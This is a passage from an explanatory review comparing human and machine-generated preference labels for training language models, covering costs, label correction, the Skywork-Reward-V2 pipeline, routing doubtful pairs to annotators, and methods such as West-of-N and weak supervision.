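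The researchers trained a reward model on the human labels and reversed the labels that conflicted with its scores. This changed a quarter of the labels in Anthropic-HH and a fifth in TL;DR. With the cleaner labels, the win rates rose to 55.7% for Anthropic-HH and 60.2% for TL;DR.

Even a very small labeller can compete with the original human labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had them label the rest. They then trained larger policies on the new labels, giving each pair the weight

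$$c = 2\,\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 1$$

A gap of 0.1 between the labeller's two scores gives a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76, so near-ties have little influence. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

A reward model judged that comparison, each policy was trained only once, and the human labels had no weights. The starting models also differed, because each had been fine-tuned on the answers its own labeller preferred. Without the weights, the small models' labels still beat the human ones on harmlessness pairs but not on helpfulness pairs, which is close to the pattern in the 2023 study.

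In a smaller test in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four paid human annotators compared policies trained on machine labels with policies trained on 50,000 original Anthropic-HH labels. The machine labels came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. With DPO, the probe's labels produced worse policies than the original labels but clearly better ones than random labels. With identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, the probe's labels produced a better policy than the original labels.

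IPO may have helped because it trains toward a fixed margin between the two answers, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The fixed margin limits how far a wrong label can push the policy. The annotators judged IPO on only one model, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

### What the same money buys

A human preference label costs $1 to more than $10, while a machine label costs less than $0.01, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The ratio varies with the task and the year. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that machine labels were more than ten times cheaper. *HRLAIF* (2024) put the cost of labelling nine answers to one prompt at ¥0.35 with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 with three people labelling each pair.

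In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine labels at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on crowd-work costs reported in 2022. Their synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and answers. Qwen3-32B then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the label.

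Repeated judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on about 105,000 helpfulness pairs. A single verdict would match the majority verdict about 92% of the time, so the developer pays roughly 32 times as much for judging to change about 8% of the labels.

The researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the winning answers and then with DPO. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on it, after which more data stopped helping. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when spending rose to $1,000.

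A budget of $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs but only 769 human-labelled ones, and training on those 769 barely improved the models. With $13,000, which buys 10,000 human labels, training on HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled under written guidelines, beat the best synthetic result for two of the three base models.

On summarization, human data never caught up. The best synthetic policy built on Llama-3.1-8B won 72% of comparisons, against 59% for the one trained on $13,000 of human labels. A small amount of human data even made Qwen-2.5-7B worse:

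| Human-labelled pairs | Cost | Win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

In summarization, 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars, trained a better Qwen policy than 12,000 human-labelled pairs did. Price can't explain the whole gap, because the prompts and answers differed as well as the labels. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones, and the policies learned to imitate the winning answers before DPO. The experiment therefore compares two complete datasets and can't show which labeller chose better.

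The judge model is another weak point because it may share preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. The judge was about as reliable as a person, but samples of 50 are too small to reveal a moderate bias.

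Labels aren't good just because they come from humans. Policies trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, performed worse than the untrained models in all three model families. Lee and colleagues had also tried this dataset, and after they corrected for length, neither human nor machine labels gave a meaningful improvement.

### Mixing the two, or correcting one with the other

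Simply training on both human and machine labels has worked poorly. Lee and colleagues found no gain over human labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On summarization, Llama policies trained on the mix won 52% to 56% of comparisons, less than policies trained on either source alone.

When 95% of the budget goes to human labels, it buys 9,500 human-labelled summary pairs, and the remaining 5% buys about 33,500 synthetic ones. Machine labels therefore make up most of the training data. If they contain a systematic error, the human labels are too few to outweigh it.

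The human labels can instead measure the error. The prediction-powered correction described earlier for win rates also works for a training loss. Suppose a judge labels $N$ pairs, and people label a further random sample of $n$ pairs that the judge labels too. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\text{judge}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_j(\text{human}) - \ell_j(\text{judge})\bigr]$$

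The bracket is zero when the person and the judge agree and $-m$ when they disagree, where $m$ is the policy's DPO margin in favour of the answer the person chose. Each disagreement therefore adds a constant push towards the human choice.

With 1,000 human labels, 100,000 machine labels and 75% agreement, the correction comes entirely from about 250 disagreements, each with 100 times the weight of a machine-labelled pair. The term $-m$ has no lower limit, so a large policy could keep reducing the loss by memorizing those 250 pairs without learning what they have in common. A practical method has to limit this.

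Two recent papers report gains from similar corrections. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) found that correcting the judge's bias produced better policies than mixing the labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) also builds on prediction-powered inference, and its advantage was largest when verifiable gold labels were scarcest.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human labels

The most detailed account of a combined system is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu and colleagues used a small amount of human work to filter 40 million public preference pairs. They then trained reward models on the 26 million pairs that remained. The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

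1. A language model describes each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging it.
2. People label some of the pairs, following a written protocol. They may use search engines and language models, and must check facts and run code, but the final decision is theirs. These gold labels form the validation set.
3. Several language models label other pairs. A reward model trains on these silver labels, and the researchers keep the version that best matches the gold labels.
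4. The system finds gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieves similar unlabelled pairs from the pool.
5. For each retrieved pair, it also finds similar gold pairs and puts up to eight of them in the judges' prompt as examples. The judges vote, and their silver labels go into the next round of training.

In step 4, if the reward model gives the gold-preferred answer a probability $p$ of being better, the system retrieves up to $k$ similar pairs:

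$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each wrong prediction by the reward model adds eight new pairs, each correct prediction made with 60% confidence adds four, and each correct prediction made with 90% confidence adds one. This concentrates the machine labelling on the reward model's known weaknesses.

The second stage needs no new human labels. Language models judge only the pairs whose existing label disagrees with the best reward model from the first stage, again with gold examples in the prompt. A label is kept if it agrees with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, and with either the judges or the best first-stage reward model. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models together would keep and 92% of those the models would reverse.

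#### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of labelling to find out which parts of the system mattered, and measured each resulting reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points to the score of a model trained on the starting data, which could be chance. Filtering with human labels added 2.3 points. Putting gold examples in the judges' prompts gave a score 0.9 points higher than using the same judges without them, and people didn't have to label the new pairs.

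Human labels improved the reward model much less when people worked without guidance or machine help. In a separate test, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, a gain of 0.4 points. Adding the descriptions and guidelines raised it to 72.1. The full protocol, in which people also used search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2, a gain of 3.2 points over the starting model.

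The advantage of human guidance grew over the eight rounds. Training on the filtered data raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 79.0 with human guidance, but only to 74.2 when language models and a reward model did all the filtering. When the researchers also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and trained on those, the score was 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it.

These are all benchmark scores, which only weakly predict how well trained policies perform, as the previous section showed. Most of the benchmarks' labels also come from automatic methods, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

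An appendix describes policies trained with the finished reward models. The table gives their average scores on four automatic chat benchmarks.

| Policy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Trained with the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

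Policies trained with the new reward model were better by this measure, even though it is less than a third the size of the older one. But the two reward models also differ in the amount of data and in how people were involved, so we can't tell from the table how much the human labels contributed.

The same appendix includes a human evaluation, which measured how often reward models agreed with human labels on a private test set. The best of the three new models tested agreed on 81.2% of pairs, and GPT-4o agreed on 74.3%. The evaluation didn't test whether people would prefer the trained policies.

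### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Another way to divide the work is routing, in which a machine labels every pair and people relabel the ones it probably got wrong. To find those pairs, Xu and colleagues label the dataset with GPT-4o, train a reward model on those labels, and rank every pair by how strongly the reward model supports its label.

If the reward model strongly agrees with a pair's existing label, the label is probably correct, so the system keeps it. If the model scores the other answer clearly higher, the system reverses the label without human review. People start by labelling the pairs just above that cut-off, where the model disagrees with the existing label less clearly. The next reward model trains on the pairs with strong agreement and four copies of each human-labelled pair, and the cycle repeats. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

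When people labelled 6% of the Anthropic-HH pairs, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs added only about 1 point. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7% of the pairs.

Besides choosing the right pairs, the researchers duplicated the human labels and dropped the doubtful machine ones. Accuracy on Anthropic-HH after five rounds was 87.7% with both steps and 75.8% with neither. A few thousand corrections have little effect if the training data still contains the errors they should correct.

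The trained policies ranked in the same order. On Anthropic-HH, the policy trained on routed labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 55.7% for the policy trained with human labels on every pair and 52.5% for the one trained with randomly chosen human labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.8%, respectively.

The "human" labels in these experiments came from existing datasets rather than new annotators, and a reward model had already reversed 20% to 25% of them. The reversals removed many of the labels that are hard for a reward model to learn, which probably made it easier for the system to fill in the rest. The 6% figure is therefore optimistic for real annotators, who disagree most on close pairs.

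Routing also depends on the machine's errors looking unusual. A consistent bias in the labeller can make wrong labels look right and correct ones look wrong, as with the pair-by-pair corrections described earlier. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, from the pairs with the strongest support.

### Stretching a small set of human labels

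Some methods make new labels from old human ones by choosing pairs that are easy to label. *West-of-N*, by Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), first trains a base reward model on human labels. The policy then generates 64 answers to each new prompt, and the base model selects the best and the worst as a new pair. A second reward model is trained on both the human pairs and the new ones.

The best and worst of 64 answers usually differ more than two random answers do, so the base model is less likely to put them in the wrong order. The researchers prove that if the model's predicted probabilities are always within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, a new label is correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$, which is 80% for an error of 0.1. This guarantee can only hold if some pair among the 64 answers has a practically certain winner, because if people were evenly split on every pair, even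 a perfect base model would be right only half the time.

Pace and colleagues compared the method with buying more human labels. The table shows the results on Reddit summaries, where GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the starting model.

| Labels used to train the reward model | Accuracy on human labels | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| Half, plus labels from PaLM 2 | 71.1% | 68.8% |
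| Half, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| All of the human labels | 71.6% | 70.6% |

Adding the new pairs had about the same effect as doubling the human labels, and both changed the win rate by less than 2 points. The effects were larger in a test on harmless replies, where the reward model picked the best of 64 answers without any policy training. The win rate rose from 72.3% to 81.8% with West-of-N and to 82.7% with all the human labels. Adding PaLM 2's labels lowered it to 67.2%, so the advantage of machine labels on harmlessness in the 2023 study doesn't hold for every labeller and set-up.

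Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers makes random errors rarer but can make systematic ones worse. If the base model scores long answers slightly too high, the top-scoring answer out of 64 is likely to be unusually long, and the next reward model will learn a stronger version of that bias.

Weak supervision replaces the labelling model with simple rules, such as "prefer the longer answer" or "prefer the answer with fewer offensive words". *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used nine rules for Anthropic-HH. A statistical model then estimated how reliable each rule was and combined their votes. The length rule applied to 89% of pairs but was right on only 52% of them. The rule about offensive words applied to 1.3% of pairs and was right on 60% of them.

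Such rules are too weak to add much. If five independent rules are each right 53% of the time, their majority vote is right about 56% of the time, and by the exchange rate given earlier, it takes about 70 of these majority labels to replace one gold label. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the extra labels helped reward models that had very few original labels, but the benefit faded as the number of originals grew. The length rule was right 70% of the time on MT-Bench, so rules may do better on other data, but a reward model trained on their labels may just learn to favour length.

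### Where each kind of label is worth buying

The strongest argument for machine labels is their lower cost, followed closely by their speed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total of roughly 100,000 labels was too small, and collected too slowly, for online training.

A language model can score the policy's new answers directly, so there is no reward model to go out of date. Lee and colleagues had a model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They preferred the new summaries to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a labeller of the same size in 60% of comparisons.

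Machine labels have also recently become well suited to questions with checkable answers. *HRLAIF* found in 2024 that GPT-3.5's labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. By 2025, Liu and colleagues considered language models more reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code.

Human labels matter more when the choice depends on taste. The table shows how often different labellers matched the gold labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

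| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Without guidance, the models trailed unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. The gold labels came from people who had guidelines and tools, so comparing guided models with unaided people may favour the models, which had the same kind of guidance. The comparison still suggests that models can apply a standard supplied by people more consistently than unaided people can.

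People are also needed to check whether a machine labeller still works on new kinds of output. None of these training studies tests this directly. The best evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety's automated judge of freelance work, which rated newer models' work far too highly. Without new human labels, the inflated ratings would have looked like real improvement in the models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer with a fixed budget assume prices of $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver label guided by gold examples and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 could pay for a combination of 50,000 gold labels, 300,000 silver labels and a million filtered pairs. The best split depends on the task. A company whose users care mainly about tone should probably spend more on human labels than one that trains a coding assistant.

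Some of the gold labels should stay out of the labelling system. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team used the same gold set to select the reward model, guide the search for new pairs and provide examples for the judges, so accuracy on that set would overstate accuracy on new pairs. The team kept a separate set of human labels as a check. If a reward model is right about 75% of the time, 1,000 such labels give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.
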